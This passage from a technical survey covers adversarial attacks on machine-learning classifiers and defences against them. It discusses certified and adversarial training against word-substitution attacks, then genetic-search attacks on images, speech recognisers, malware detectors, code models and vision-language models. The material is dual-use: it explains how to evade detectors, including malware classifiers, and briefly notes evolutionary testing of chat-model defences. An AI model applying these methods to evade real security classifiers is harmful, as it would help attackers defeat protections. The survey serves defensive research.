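Jia and colleagues measured upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy using 1,000 IMDB reviews and a genetic search with a population of 60 and 40 generations. One convolutional network, trained on reviews plus randomly altered copies, kept 35.2% accuracy under attack but had a certified accuracy of only 0.3%, so its robust accuracy could be anywhere between those figures. A second network, trained with their own method, had 75.0% accuracy under attack and 74.2% certified accuracy, a difference of about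 eight reviews.

A developer can lower the upper estimate by running several attacks and counting a text as a survivor only if all of them fail. If two attacks each flip 30% of the texts, and half of the texts flipped by each are also flipped by the other, 55% survive both, compared with 70% for either attack alone.

Papers also calculate accuracy under attack differently. Some divide by all test texts, others by only the texts that the classifier labeled correctly before the attack. If a classifier labels 80% of texts correctly before the attack and still labels 90% of those correctly under attack, it scores 72% by the first method and 90% by the second.

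### Adding altered texts to the training data

Researchers first tried to defend the classifier by training it on the attack's output. Alzantot and colleagues generated 1,000 adversarial examples from IMDB training reviews, added them to the training set with their correct labels, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model classified the added examples with nearly 100% accuracy, but it was no harder to attack on test reviews. They call the experiment preliminary and attribute the lack of improvement to the diversity of the altered texts.

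Zang and colleagues ran a similar test on SST-2. They added 692 altered sentences to the original training set, enlarging it by 10%, then retrained their LSTM and attacked it again. The table shows how many percentage points each attack's success rate fell, depending on which attack had produced the added sentences.

| Attack on the retrained model | Success rate before | Genetic examples | Greedy examples | Swarm examples | Swarm examples, valid only |
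|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 67.7% | 2.6 | 0.6 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Greedy with WordNet | 73.3% | 2.7 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Particle swarm with HowNet | 93.8% | 1.1 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 4.3 |

With 1,000 texts per test, a difference of about two points between success rates near 70% could easily be chance. Even after the largest fall, the genetic attack succeeded more than 62% of the time. For the last column, Zang and colleagues selected by hand 692 sentences that had kept their original label. Training on these helped most against all three attacks, probably because an invalid example teaches the classifier a wrong label.

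A fixed batch does so little partly because it is tiny compared with the search space. The 1,000 examples provide one version each for 4% of the training reviews, while the median review has 10^31 possible versions. A classifier doesn't have to see every version, because if it learned from one review that "horrific" means the same as "terrible", it could apply this to others. But at 15 substitutions per 100-word review, the batch contains at most 15,000 substitutions, many of them repeats, while the vocabulary Jia and colleagues used allows up to about 200,000 different ones. A large network can also memorize 1,000 texts without learning that any two words are interchangeable.

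The batch is also out of date as soon as training ends, because the attack found those texts by searching for the old model's mistakes. When the attack runs again, it searches for the new model's mistakes.

Adding altered examples to the training data improves robustness, but only up to a point. Jia and colleagues added four randomly altered copies of every training review, which raised their convolutional network's accuracy under genetic attack from 7.9% to 35.2%. Even with up to 64 copies per review, they could not reach high robustness. In *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained BERT with up to four adversarial examples, rather than random ones, for every SST-2 training sentence. Robustness improved with each addition but levelled off once the training set was four to five times its original size.

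The standard defense for image classifiers is to train on new adversarial examples, generated against the current model at every step. A genetic search is too slow for this. Alzantot and colleagues report 43.5 seconds for a successful attack, and at that rate one pass through 25,000 training reviews would take over 12 days on one graphics processor.

### Bounding the score with intervals

Jia and colleagues use interval bound propagation to calculate a range that must contain the classifier's score for every permitted version of a text, so they don't need to search for substitutions.

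It is simplest on an additive classifier like the earlier invented one, which labels a text positive when its word weights sum to more than 0. Take the three-word review "Terrible. Good music." The weights are −2.0 for "terrible", 0.8 for "good" and 0 for "music", so the sum is −1.2 and the label is negative. Suppose the only permitted substitution is "horrific" (−0.9) for "terrible". Then the first word contributes between −2.0 and −0.9, and the other two are fixed:

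lowest sum = −2.0 + 0.8 + 0 = −1.2
highest sum = −0.9 + 0.8 + 0 = −0.1.

The whole range is below 0, so the classifier labels every permitted version negative and the review has a certificate. If the rules also permit replacing "good" with "great" (1.3), the highest sum rises to 0.4 and the review loses its certificate. In this case an attack would succeed, because the classifier labels "Horrific. Great music." positive.

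With an additive classifier, each end of the range is always the score of an actual version of the text, so the bound is exact. It also takes little computation, because a 40-word text requires adding up only 40 ranges, however many versions the text has.

### Intervals in a neural network

In a neural network, interval bound propagation calculates a range for every number, one layer at a time.

1. **Word vectors.** For each coordinate, take the smallest and largest value among the word and its permitted substitutes. Together these ranges form a box that contains all the vectors.
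2. **Weighted sums.** To find the largest possible value of a·x + b, multiply each positive weight by the upper end of its input's range and each negative weight by the lower end. Swap the ends to find the smallest value.
3. **Functions that never decrease.** Apply the function to both ends. The most common is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0.
4. **Score.** If the final range lies entirely on the correct side of the boundary, the text has a certificate.

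Jia and colleagues also worked out rules for the other operations that language models need. For example, an LSTM multiplies pairs of numbers that each have a range, and the smallest and largest possible products are always among the four products of the ranges' end points.

This invented example uses a network with two input coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units, h₁ and h₂. The network labels a text positive when the score s is above 0. The text is the single word "terrible", and its only substitute is "horrific".

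| Quantity | "terrible" | "horrific" | Calculated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | 1 | 1 | 0 to 2 |
| h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| s = h₁ − h₂ − 1.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 to 0.5 |

The network labels both words negative, so it is robust on this text. But the calculated range extends to 0.5, so the certificate fails. The box around the two vectors includes the point (1, 1), which would score 0.5 although no word is there. The lower end of the range is too low because it combines h₁ = 0 with h₂ = 1, which no single input produces.

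These errors can grow from layer to layer, so a network trained in the ordinary way rarely gets certificates even where it is robust.

### Certified training

Jia and colleagues deal with this by training the network to have narrow ranges. For each training text they calculate the ordinary loss f and the highest loss u that the range permits, and minimize

(1 − κ) · f + κ · u,

where κ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the worst case gets.

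In the small network, the standard loss for a negative text is ln(1 + e^s). The loss is 0.20 for "terrible" and 0.97 at the top of the range, so with κ = 0.5 the total is 0.59. Suppose training moves the vector for "horrific" from (0, 1) to (1, 0.2), closer to "terrible". The range for s shrinks to between −1.5 and −1.1, which is enough to certify the text, and the total falls to 0.24.

Moving the vectors is essential to the method. The network starts from fixed GloVe vectors and learns a layer that transforms each one before the box is drawn. Without this setup, Jia and colleagues could not train a convolutional network to more than 52.2% certified accuracy on their development reviews. They also start training with boxes of zero size and enlarge them gradually. Using full-size boxes from the start lowered certified accuracy by five points.

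The table gives their IMDB results. The bag-of-words model averages the word vectors and ignores word order.

| Training | Model | Accuracy under genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Bag of words | 9.6% | 0.8% |
| | Convolutional network | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| | LSTM | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| With random altered copies | Bag of words | 34.6% | 3.5% |
| | Convolutional network | 35.2% | 0.3% |
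| | LSTM | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| Certified | Bag of words | 70.5% | 68.9% |
| | Convolutional network | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| | LSTM | 64.7% | 63.0% |

The LSTM does worst under certified training, perhaps because the ranges widen with every word it processes.

Certified training also changed the kind of errors the network made. The attack sometimes flipped the normally trained network's label with one or two substitutions. For example, the network labelled a review containing "I've finally found a movie worse than" negative, but labelled it positive when "discovered" replaced "found". Other reviews needed many changes. After certified training, the attack either succeeded with a couple of changes or failed. Most of the remaining errors were on reviews where the network had been unsure before any substitution. It had over 70% confidence in the correct label in only 14% of these errors, compared with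 92% of the normally trained network's errors.

Certified training lowered the convolutional network's accuracy on ordinary reviews from 89% to 81%. The certified network reached only 86% even on its own training reviews, and making it larger didn't help. Based on the figures for normal and certified training, it makes fewer mistakes overall than the normally trained network only if attackers alter more than about 11% of the reviews it receives.

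Each pass through the training data takes two to four times as long as normal. In testing, calculating certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took over 3 hours.

### Mapping synonyms to one code

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, use a simpler defence. They replace every word with a code that it shares with its synonyms, and then train the classifier normally. If "terrible" and "horrific" have the same code, swapping them doesn't change the classifier's input.

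Their algorithm goes through the vocabulary from the most common word to the rarest. It gives each word without a code the code of its nearest synonym that already has one. If there is none, the word becomes its own code. The algorithm then gives the same code to any of the word's synonyms that still lack one. A word's synonyms are the 10 nearest words within a distance of 0.5 in the counter-fitted vectors.

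Giving one code to all words connected by any chain of synonyms would make "good" and "bad" indistinguishable to the classifier, because such a chain links them in the vocabulary of Jia and colleagues. To limit this, the algorithm puts a word that lies between two existing groups in the nearer one and doesn't merge them. But the word may then have permitted substitutes in the other group, and these are the swaps an attacker can still use. The classifier also loses information, such as the difference in strength between two words with the same code.

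### Voting over random substitutions

Interval bounds work poorly on large models such as BERT. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) instead uses randomized smoothing, which needs only the classifier's predicted labels. To classify a text, it makes many copies, replaces each word in each copy with a random word from its neighbourhood, classifies all the copies, and returns the most common label.

The vote is hard to shift because neighbouring words have similar neighbourhoods. If an attacker replaces "terrible" with "horrific", the random copies still come mostly from the same pool. Let q be the share of a word's neighbourhood that it has in common with its synonym's, in the worst case. If the attacker can change R words, the share of votes for any label can change by at most

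Q = 1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_R.

The text has a certificate if the winning label leads the runner-up by more than 2Q. With three replaceable words and an overlap of 95% each, Q is 0.14, and a vote of 90% to 10% is easily enough. With 20 such words, Q is 0.64, and even a unanimous vote is not enough. Long reviews can therefore get certificates only if most overlaps are complete. Ye and colleagues achieve this by using neighbourhoods of up to 100 words. When a group of connected synonyms has fewer than 100 words, they all share the same neighbourhood, so their overlap is complete.

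Larger neighbourhoods can raise certified accuracy but lower ordinary accuracy. With a convolutional network on IMDB, raising the limit from 20 words to 100 increased certified accuracy from 65.6% to 81.2%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 88.5% to 88.1%. At a limit of 1,000, the copies had lost so much of their meaning that ordinary accuracy fell to 67.5%.

With BERT, certified accuracy on IMDB reached 87.35%. On Amazon reviews, the method's certified accuracy with a convolutional network was only 24.9%, compared with 14.0% for interval bounds. Because the votes come from a sample, these certificates have a small chance of error, which the developer chooses.

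### Training on blended word vectors

Adversarial training becomes fast enough if the training attack can use gradients. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021) describes a defence called ASCC, in which the attack can replace a word's vector with any weighted average of the vectors in the word's substitution set. Because the weights can change smoothly, the attack can use gradients to find the average that raises the loss most, and the classifier trains on that average.

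The set of all such averages, the convex hull, is the smallest region without gaps or dents that contains every substitute. It is tighter than a box. In the small network above, the averages of "terrible" and "horrific" lie on the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which excludes the troublesome corner at (1, 1), and the score there never rises above −0.5. But a gradient search can miss the worst average, so this training provides no certificate.

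### Growth bounds

Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, try to make the network less sensitive to its inputs in general. Their growth bound matrix M contains, for each output i and input coordinate j, a number at least as large as the derivative of the output can ever be. If a substitution moves the input coordinates by δ₁, δ₂ and so on, output i can change by at most

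M_i1 · |δ₁| + M_i2 · |δ₂| + …

For example, if the entries are 0.5 and 0.2 and the movements are 0.4 and 1.0, the output changes by at most 0.4. Training adds the sum of all the entries to the loss, which pushes the entries down.

They compared this defence with the earlier defences on IMDB, using the 2018 genetic attack and other attacks. ATFL in the table is another form of adversarial training that uses gradients. The LSTM reads each review in both directions.

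| Defence | Convolutional: ordinary | Convolutional: genetic attack | LSTM: ordinary | LSTM: genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 2.6% | 89.1% | 1.6% |
| Interval bounds | 81.7% | 76.0% | 77.6% | 67.8% |
| Synonym codes | 87.6% | 63.5% | 86.8% | 63.7% |
| ATFL | 85.0% | 66.8% | 85.1% | 75.5% |
| ASCC | 84.8% | 75.5% | 84.3% | 76.8% |
| Growth bound matrix | 90.2% | 76.6% | 89.6% | 77.8% |

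Against genetic search, the new method beats the best older one by a point or less, a difference that could be due to chance with 1,000 reviews. Its advantage is that it doesn't lower ordinary accuracy. It also trains faster, taking 25 seconds per pass for the LSTM compared with nearly five minutes for interval bounds.

Bouri and Saoud claim a "certified robust accuracy" of 84.3% on IMDB, but this is the accuracy that remained after a particle swarm attack, so it is only an upper estimate of robust accuracy. The paper's comparison with interval bounds uses the same column of results. The 84.3% is also strange because the same defence, the growth bound matrix, kept only 76.3% accuracy under the greedy PWWS attack. For every older defence with a convolutional network, the two attacks left accuracies within about a point of each other. The results for the older defences may come from attacks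 with different settings.

BERT's reported accuracy under attack rose from 10.3% without a defence to 90.6% with the defence, but the test used only TextFooler, a greedy search. The defence needs testing against genetic or beam search before a developer relies on it.

*S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) also limits the second derivatives, which measure how quickly the sensitivity changes. They reason that a population-based search can find substitutions that work only in combination, and that second derivatives describe such interactions. They report large gains against genetic, swarm and PWWS attacks. However, their accuracy under attack counts only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, while the 2025 paper describes its test texts as a random sample. On Yahoo's topic questions, one network has an ordinary accuracy of 63.3% but an accuracy under swarm attack of 90.7%, which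 would be impossible if the mislabelled texts were also counted.

Multiplying each figure by the classifier's ordinary accuracy gives a rough share of all texts.

| Classifier and test set | Growth bound matrix, genetic attack | S-GBT, as reported | S-GBT, share of all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, IMDB | 76.6% | 83.0% | 66% |
| LSTM, IMDB | 77.8% | 85.6% | 76% |
| Convolutional, Yahoo | 66.1% | 89.0% | 56% |
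| LSTM, Yahoo | 67.0% | 87.5% | 58% |

If the older figures do cover all texts, the 2026 method is less robust than its predecessor in all four cases. The paper also presents the 90.7% as certified accuracy, although it too was only measured under an attack.

The theory also has a gap. The matrix M already limits the change in the output, so the second term that Bouri and colleagues add only widens the guaranteed range for the same M. Any benefit must come from the term's effect on training. For the LSTM, they calculate the second-derivative bound only for the last step in each direction. A substitution elsewhere in a review changes the information that reaches this step, but the bound doesn't limit that change.

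### Removing the dominant direction

PuRe, a 2025 defence by Wang and colleagues, modifies the vectors in the final layer of a model like BERT, which has one for each word or word fragment. It finds the direction in which a text's vectors vary most, the first principal component, and subtracts it from all of them. The model then combines the resulting vectors and trains as usual, without altered texts or substitution sets. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that one dominant direction lets attackers easily push a text across the classifier's decision boundary, and that spreading the information more evenly makes this harder.

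The table shows accuracy on SST-2.

| Model | Directions removed | No attack | TextFooler | TextBugger | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | none | 92.1% | 6.3% | 30.4% | 13.8% |
| BERT | 1 | 90.9% | 30.4% | 47.2% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | none | 93.5% | 5.7% | 34.7% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1 | 91.4% | 9.1% | 34.3% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 | 91.2% | 13.2% | 39.8% | 21.9% |

For BERT this is a large improvement with little downside, though TextFooler still flips two thirds of the sentences. The effect on Qwen2.5, a newer generative model, is much weaker. All three attacks are greedy, so the results don't show how well PuRe would resist a genetic search. PuRe also provides no certificate of robustness.

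### What a certificate doesn't cover

Every certificate described here depends on a list of permitted substitutes. Jia and colleagues prove that no combination of words from their sets will flip a review, but an attacker can use words outside those sets. HowNet offers about four times as many substitutes per word as the counter-fitted vectors, and the proof doesn't cover most of them. It also doesn't cover misspellings, deletions or insertions.

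The results for SAFER show how much this can matter. Ye and colleagues argue that their BERT model, which has a certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDB, must be at least that accurate under TextFooler. This follows only if TextFooler takes its substitutes from their table. Bouri and Saoud list SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler's usual, looser rules as 9.5%, slightly below that of undefended BERT. On SST-2, Wang and colleagues measured 7.6% in 2025. Differences in how the defence was set up may explain part of the gap, but neither result contradicts the proof.

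Ye and colleagues suggest adding an "unknown word" token to every substitution set as a crude way to cover words outside the list. A developer could also enlarge the sets, but that makes robustness harder to prove and lets in more words with different meanings. For example, a classifier trained to give the same label whether a review says "dull" or "subdued" is guaranteed to withstand that swap, but it will also miss the difference when the reviewer intends one.

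## Genetic search against images, speech, source code and other inputs

The genetic loop does not require its candidates to be texts. To run it on another kind of input, an attacker has to redefine how to represent a candidate, how to mutate it, how to combine two candidates, what fitness measures, and when an altered input counts as "the same" as the original.

| Input | Candidate | Mutation | Combining two candidates | Fitness | What keeps it the same |
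|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review | words from the substitution sets | replace one word | each word from either parent | probability of the wrong label | synonyms only, and a cap on changes |
| Image, all pixels | a small change to every pixel value | add noise to some values | each value from either parent | target label's probability against all the others | a limit on each value's change |
| Image, one pixel | the position and colour of one pixel | shift by the difference between two other candidates | none | probability of the target or true label | all other pixels stay as they were |
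| Speech clip | noise added to the recording | add more noise at some points | each point from either parent | score for the target word or phrase | the noise stays quiet |
| File checked for malware | an altered file | a random edit | none | the detector's score | the file still behaves as before |
| Source code | a list of variables and their new names | rename a variable | new names from both parents | fall in confidence in the right answer | the program still does the same thing |

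The last column is hardest to get right for reviews. Some of the other inputs have a much simpler rule.

### Textual entailment

An entailment model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Alzantot and colleagues ran their 2018 word attack on 500 SNLI pairs that such a model had classified correctly. The attack could change only the hypothesis, and had to turn "entailment" into "contradiction" or the reverse. It succeeded on 70% of the pairs and changed 23% of the words, compared with 97% and 14.7% on IMDB.

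They attribute the lower success rate to the shortness of SNLI hypotheses, which average 9 words, so the 25% cap allows only two changes. A typical successful attack changed 23% of the words, which is also about two, so it used its whole allowance. If every word had 4 substitutes, there would be 9 × 4 = 36 ways to change one word. There would also be 36 pairs of words with 16 combinations of substitutes each, or 576 ways to change two, for a total of 612 altered hypotheses. Under the same assumption, a 100-word review with 20 changes allowed has more than 10^32 altered versions.

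Genetic search also adds little when the sentence is short. Candidates reach the two-word cap in the second generation, and most later ones exceed it. With fixed substitution sets, an attacker could test all 612 versions using about an eighth of the 5,000 queries in a full genetic run.

Length may not explain the whole difference, because the entailment model has three labels and an attack that reached "neutral" counted as a failure. On IMDB, any flip counted as a success.

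In one successful attack, the premise was "A runner wearing purple strives for the finish line" and the hypothesis was "A runner wants to head for the finish line". Changing "runner" to "racer" in the hypothesis moved the model from 86% confidence in entailment to 43% in contradiction, the highest of the three labels. Alzantot and colleagues left out their baseline, repeated Perturb, saying it never succeeded under the cap. That is surprising, because Perturb could have made this single swap on its first call.

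### Images: GenAttack

Pixel values, unlike words, can be changed by very small amounts. *GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) changes every pixel value by at most a limit δ. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, δ is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 of 255 brightness levels. Checking this limit takes no queries. If a value goes past the limit, the search moves it back to the limit, so repeated mutations can't add up to a larger change.

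The attack is targeted, and each run follows five steps:

1. **Start.** Make six copies of the image and add random noise between −δ and δ to every value.
2. **Score.** Compute log P(target) − log P(all other labels together) for each copy.
3. **Select.** Carry over the best copy unchanged, and draw parents with a softmax of the scores.
4. **Combine.** Take each value of the child from one parent or the other.
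5. **Mutate.** Choose values with probability ρ, add noise between −αδ and αδ to them, and enforce the limit δ again.

The logarithm helps early in the search, when the target label has almost no probability. The word attack's softmax, which uses plain probabilities at a temperature of 0.3, hardly distinguishes a copy with a target probability of 0.001 from one with 0.01. Their logarithmic scores are −6.9 and −4.6, and a softmax of those scores at a temperature of 1 makes the second copy ten times as likely to become a parent.

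The printed rule for step 4 takes a value from the first parent with probability fitness₁ / (fitness₁ + fitness₂). When both parents give the target label less than half the probability, their scores are negative and the rule favours the weaker parent. With scores of −4.6 and −6.9, for example, the better parent supplies only 40% of the values. The paper calls these shares selection probabilities, so the software may use the softmax values instead.

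For large images, the search also reduces mutation when it stops making progress:

ρ = max(0.1, 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ) and α = max(0.15, 0.4 × 0.9ⁿ),

where n goes up by one whenever the best score fails to improve for 100 consecutive steps. After five such stalls, the search mutates about 30% of the values instead of 50%, and by smaller amounts. Large early mutations explore widely, while smaller ones later refine a promising image.

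The other saving comes from searching in fewer dimensions. An image for Inception-v3, the ImageNet classifier under attack, has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values. GenAttack evolves the noise on a coarser grid and stretches it to full size, so each number changes several neighbouring pixels. The paper gives the reduced size as 96. If this means 96 × 96 pixels with three colour channels, GenAttack searches over about a tenth as many values.

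Alzantot and colleagues compared GenAttack with ZOO, which estimates the gradient by slightly changing pixel values one at a time and measuring how the score changes. Each value takes two queries, so a full gradient for an ImageNet photograph would take 536,406 queries. ZOO therefore updates only some values at each step. The query counts below are medians over successful attacks.

| Test set | Success: ZOO | Success: GenAttack | Queries: ZOO | Queries: GenAttack |
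|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98% | 100% | 2,118,222 | 996 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour images) | 93.3% | 96.5% | 2,064,798 | 804 |
| ImageNet | 18% | 100% | 2,611,456 | 11,081 |

Without the coarser grid and the adaptive mutation, GenAttack needed 97,493 queries on ImageNet. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two.

GenAttack's huge advantage over ZOO is due more to ZOO's inefficiency than to a weakness of gradient estimation in general. GenAttack needed only 15% fewer queries than AutoZOOM (13,099) and 25% fewer than a method by Ilyas and colleagues (14,737), both newer gradient estimators. The ImageNet test covered just 100 images, and these 2018 results don't show how genetic search compares with later image attacks.

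GenAttack uses a population a tenth the size of the word attack's but runs for far longer. At six queries per generation, 11,081 queries cover about 1,850 generations, compared with at most 20 for the word attack. A search over pixels can continue because it has no limit on the number of changes.

### POBA-GA and the one-pixel attack

*POBA-GA* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2019) changes its fitness function partway through the search. Until the label flips, fitness is the gap between the probabilities of the true label and the most likely other label. After the flip, the function also subtracts a penalty for visible noise, so the search keeps improving the image instead of stopping.

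On three ImageNet classifiers, POBA-GA first succeeded after about 500 queries, compared with about 1,700 for AutoZOOM. But AutoZOOM succeeded on every image, while POBA-GA succeeded on 95% to 98%. These counts aren't comparable with GenAttack's 11,081 queries, because any wrong label counted as success in these tests.

The one-pixel attack takes the opposite approach to noise, leaving all but one pixel alone and letting that one take any colour. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, write each candidate as five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. They search with differential evolution, which makes a new candidate from three others:

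new = a + 0.5 × (b − c).

If the three candidates have horizontal positions 10, 20 and 14, the new one has position 10 + 0.5 × (20 − 14) = 13. The paper has a plus sign between b and c, but the standard method subtracts. The new candidate replaces its parent only if it scores better. The steps shrink as the candidates gather in one area.

With up to 400 candidates and 100 generations, altering one pixel was enough to change the label of 16% of ImageNet photographs. On the original CIFAR-10 images, the untargeted success rate was 22.6% to 35.2% for three networks. It rose to 63.5% to 72.9% on a noisier version of the dataset.

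Random search also did well on the noisier set, flipping 49.7%, 41.7% and 15.6% of labels on the three networks. Differential evolution was clearly better, but it is unclear whether the two methods had equal budgets, because the paper gives random search's budget both as 100 attempts per image and as 80,000 evaluations.

### Speech recognition

Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?*, attacked a network that recognizes single spoken words such as "yes" and "stop". Each recording lasts one second and stores the sound as a series of 16-bit numbers. The attack adds noise only to the lowest 8 bits of some of these numbers, so each number changes by less than 0.4% of the full range. Selection, crossover and mutation work much as they do for images.

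The researchers tried to make the classifier mislabel each of 500 recordings as each of nine other words, making 4,500 attacks of up to 500 generations. The attacks succeeded 87% of the time, with a median running time of 37 seconds. Twenty-three listeners labelled 1,500 of the successful clips. They heard the original word in 89% of cases, the target word in 0.6% and some other word in 9.4%. The study gives no rate for unaltered clips, so it's unclear how many of these mistakes the added noise caused. The researchers also fed the clips directly to the classifier, whereas sound from a loudspeaker would pick up echoes and background noise.

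Whole phrases are much harder because a transcription system has millions of possible outputs. In *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems*, Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues (2018) attacked DeepSpeech, which transcribes speech letter by letter. They gave each of 100 recordings a random two-word target and used the likelihood of that target as fitness. Their search raises the mutation rate when progress stalls, whereas GenAttack lowers it. The two rules may suit different stages, since a stalled search may need larger changes to escape a local optimum but smaller ones to finish.

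Taori and colleagues use genetic search until the transcription is within two characters of the target, then switch to gradient estimation. Because a five-second recording has 80,000 values, gradient estimation tests only 100 random ones in each round. After 3,000 generations, 35% of the recordings produced the exact target.

The reported similarity of 89.25% between output and target is less informative, because it is calculated by dividing the number of wrong characters by the length of the original transcription. If the original has 50 characters and the target has 10, an output with five wrong characters scores 90%, although half of the target is wrong. The 2022 overview *Adversarial Attacks on ASR Systems* lists later evolutionary attacks on speech recognition that use particle swarm search and co-evolution.

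### Malware detection

An altered malicious file is useless to an attacker if it no longer works, so a genetic search for such files tests their behaviour instead of limiting changes to synonyms. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) describes an earlier attack of this kind on detectors of malicious PDF files. The attack runs each variant in a sandbox, an isolated system that records what a file does, to check whether it still behaves like the original. This test is more direct than sentence similarity because it measures the property that has to stay the same.

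Developers can use the same search to compare defences. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports a test with 500 malicious files. The attack eventually evaded four classifiers on every file, so the amount of change it needed was a more useful comparison than its success rate. The smallest successful alteration changed 49 input features for the undefended classifier, 159 for one trained to meet two robustness guarantees, and 39 for one retrained on altered files. Each number comes from the single easiest file, so it shows little about a typical one.

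### Models of source code

Developers use language models to analyse programs as well as prose. A model should give the same answer if a programmer consistently renames a variable, because the program still does the same thing. Renaming is similar to synonym substitution but preserves meaning more strictly.

*Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022) represents each candidate as a list of variables paired with their new names. If one candidate renames "count" to "total" and another renames "buffer" to "store", a child can inherit both changes, and each applies wherever the variable appears. If crossover combined words position by position, as it does for reviews, the child might use "total" in one line and "count" in the next, and the program would break.

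The attack tries greedy search first and runs the genetic search only if that fails. The population has one member for each variable that can change. The genetic search reuses the greedy search's results on which new name lowers the model's confidence most for each variable.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models take images and text as input, and can describe a picture or find an object in it. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) try to alter a single image so that such a model mistakes one object for another in all four of these tasks: writing a caption, detecting objects, naming the object in a region and locating an object.

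Their method, CoEvoAttack, evolves two populations of nine candidates each. One contains embeddings close to that of the object's true category. These embeddings are lists of numbers that needn't match any real word, and the user's text doesn't change. The other contains patterns of noise confined to the object's part of the image. Noise is fitter if it moves the model's representation of the object towards the target category and away from the evolved embeddings.

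The attack moves each noise pattern a step along the model's gradient before selection, mutation and crossover, so the attacker needs access to the model's internals and can't rely on queries alone. The noise can change a pixel value by up to 32 of 255 levels, over twice GenAttack's limit on ImageNet.

On 3,000 images, CoEvoAttack fooled the model Florence-2 on all four tasks in 44.3% of cases, compared with 35.5% for CRAFT, an earlier attack. The next table shows the results when Lin and colleagues removed parts of the method. All four versions confine the noise to the object.

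| Version | All four tasks | At least three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps only | 31.1% | 44.4% |
| With evolved embeddings | 44.0% | 58.8% |
| With evolved noise | 41.4% | 58.5% |
| With both | 44.3% | 62.3% |

Evolving either population helps considerably, but evolving both scores only 0.3 points higher on the stricter measure than evolving embeddings alone, a difference that could easily be chance. The test also doesn't show that selection and crossover cause the improvement from evolving noise. Lin and colleagues prove that if one random start succeeds with probability p, at least one of K starts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 0.1 and nine starts, this is 61%. But the same formula applies to nine separate gradient attacks that never exchange anything, so a fair test would compare CoEvoAttack with nine such attacks.

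Researchers also use evolutionary search, with a language model proposing the changes, to test the defences of chat models.

### When the method carries over

Genetic search needs a score that rises when a candidate gets closer to success. Chen and colleagues tested POBA-GA on a classifier that returned only a label. They estimated each score by adding random noise to 100 copies of the candidate and counting the labels. The success rate fell from 98% to 73%, and the queries needed for a first success rose from 536 to 6,276. The latter figure looks low, because at 100 queries per score it covers only about 63 candidates, little more than one generation of 50.

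For genetic search, the score should vary fairly smoothly, but it doesn't need a usable gradient. Alzantot and colleagues tested their genetic search, GenAttack, on ImageNet classifiers that first rounded pixel values or compressed the image as a JPEG. GenAttack succeeded on 95% of images against rounding and 89% against compression, while ZOO succeeded on 8% and 0%. ZOO relies on very small changes, which rounding and compression can erase, whereas a genetic search compares candidates that differ more. Random scores are a greater problem. Against a defence that randomly removed and rebuilt parts of each CIFAR-10 image, GenAttack had to average 32 queries per score and succeeded 70% of the time.

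Crossover is useful only if parts of two candidates still make sense together. With pixel noise they always do, because each pixel value has its own limit, so a child of two permitted images is also permitted. Parts of two files may not fit together. Crossover seems to be the least essential condition, since the one-pixel attack works without it and the PDF attack selects and mutates whole files.

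The search has to check that every candidate is still the same input, so the check must be fast. A limit on changes to pixels or sound can be checked quickly, but a sandbox has to run each file, which takes longer. *Statically Detecting Adversarial Malware through Randomised Chaining* (2021) describes the genetic approach as computationally intensive and unsuitable on its own for large studies.

An attack must also stay within a limit on queries, and a low limit can favour a method other than genetic search. In *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017), a genetic search with 2,500 queries per file evaded a hardened malware detector for 50% of files, while another search method evaded it for 62%.

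Gradient estimation is likely to do better than genetic search on continuous inputs when the score varies smoothly and the candidate is already close to the target. Only a few values still need to change by then, and random mutation disturbs many that are already right. Taori and colleagues therefore switch from genetic search to gradient estimation for the last two characters. An attacker who can compute the true gradient has even less reason to use genetic search alone. Taori and colleagues cite a white-box attack on DeepSpeech that reached every target, while their own attack reached 35%.

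Greedy search is the better first choice when an input has few parts and few options for each, as with the variables in a short program or the words in a nine-word sentence. An attacker can then run a genetic search on the inputs where greedy search fails.
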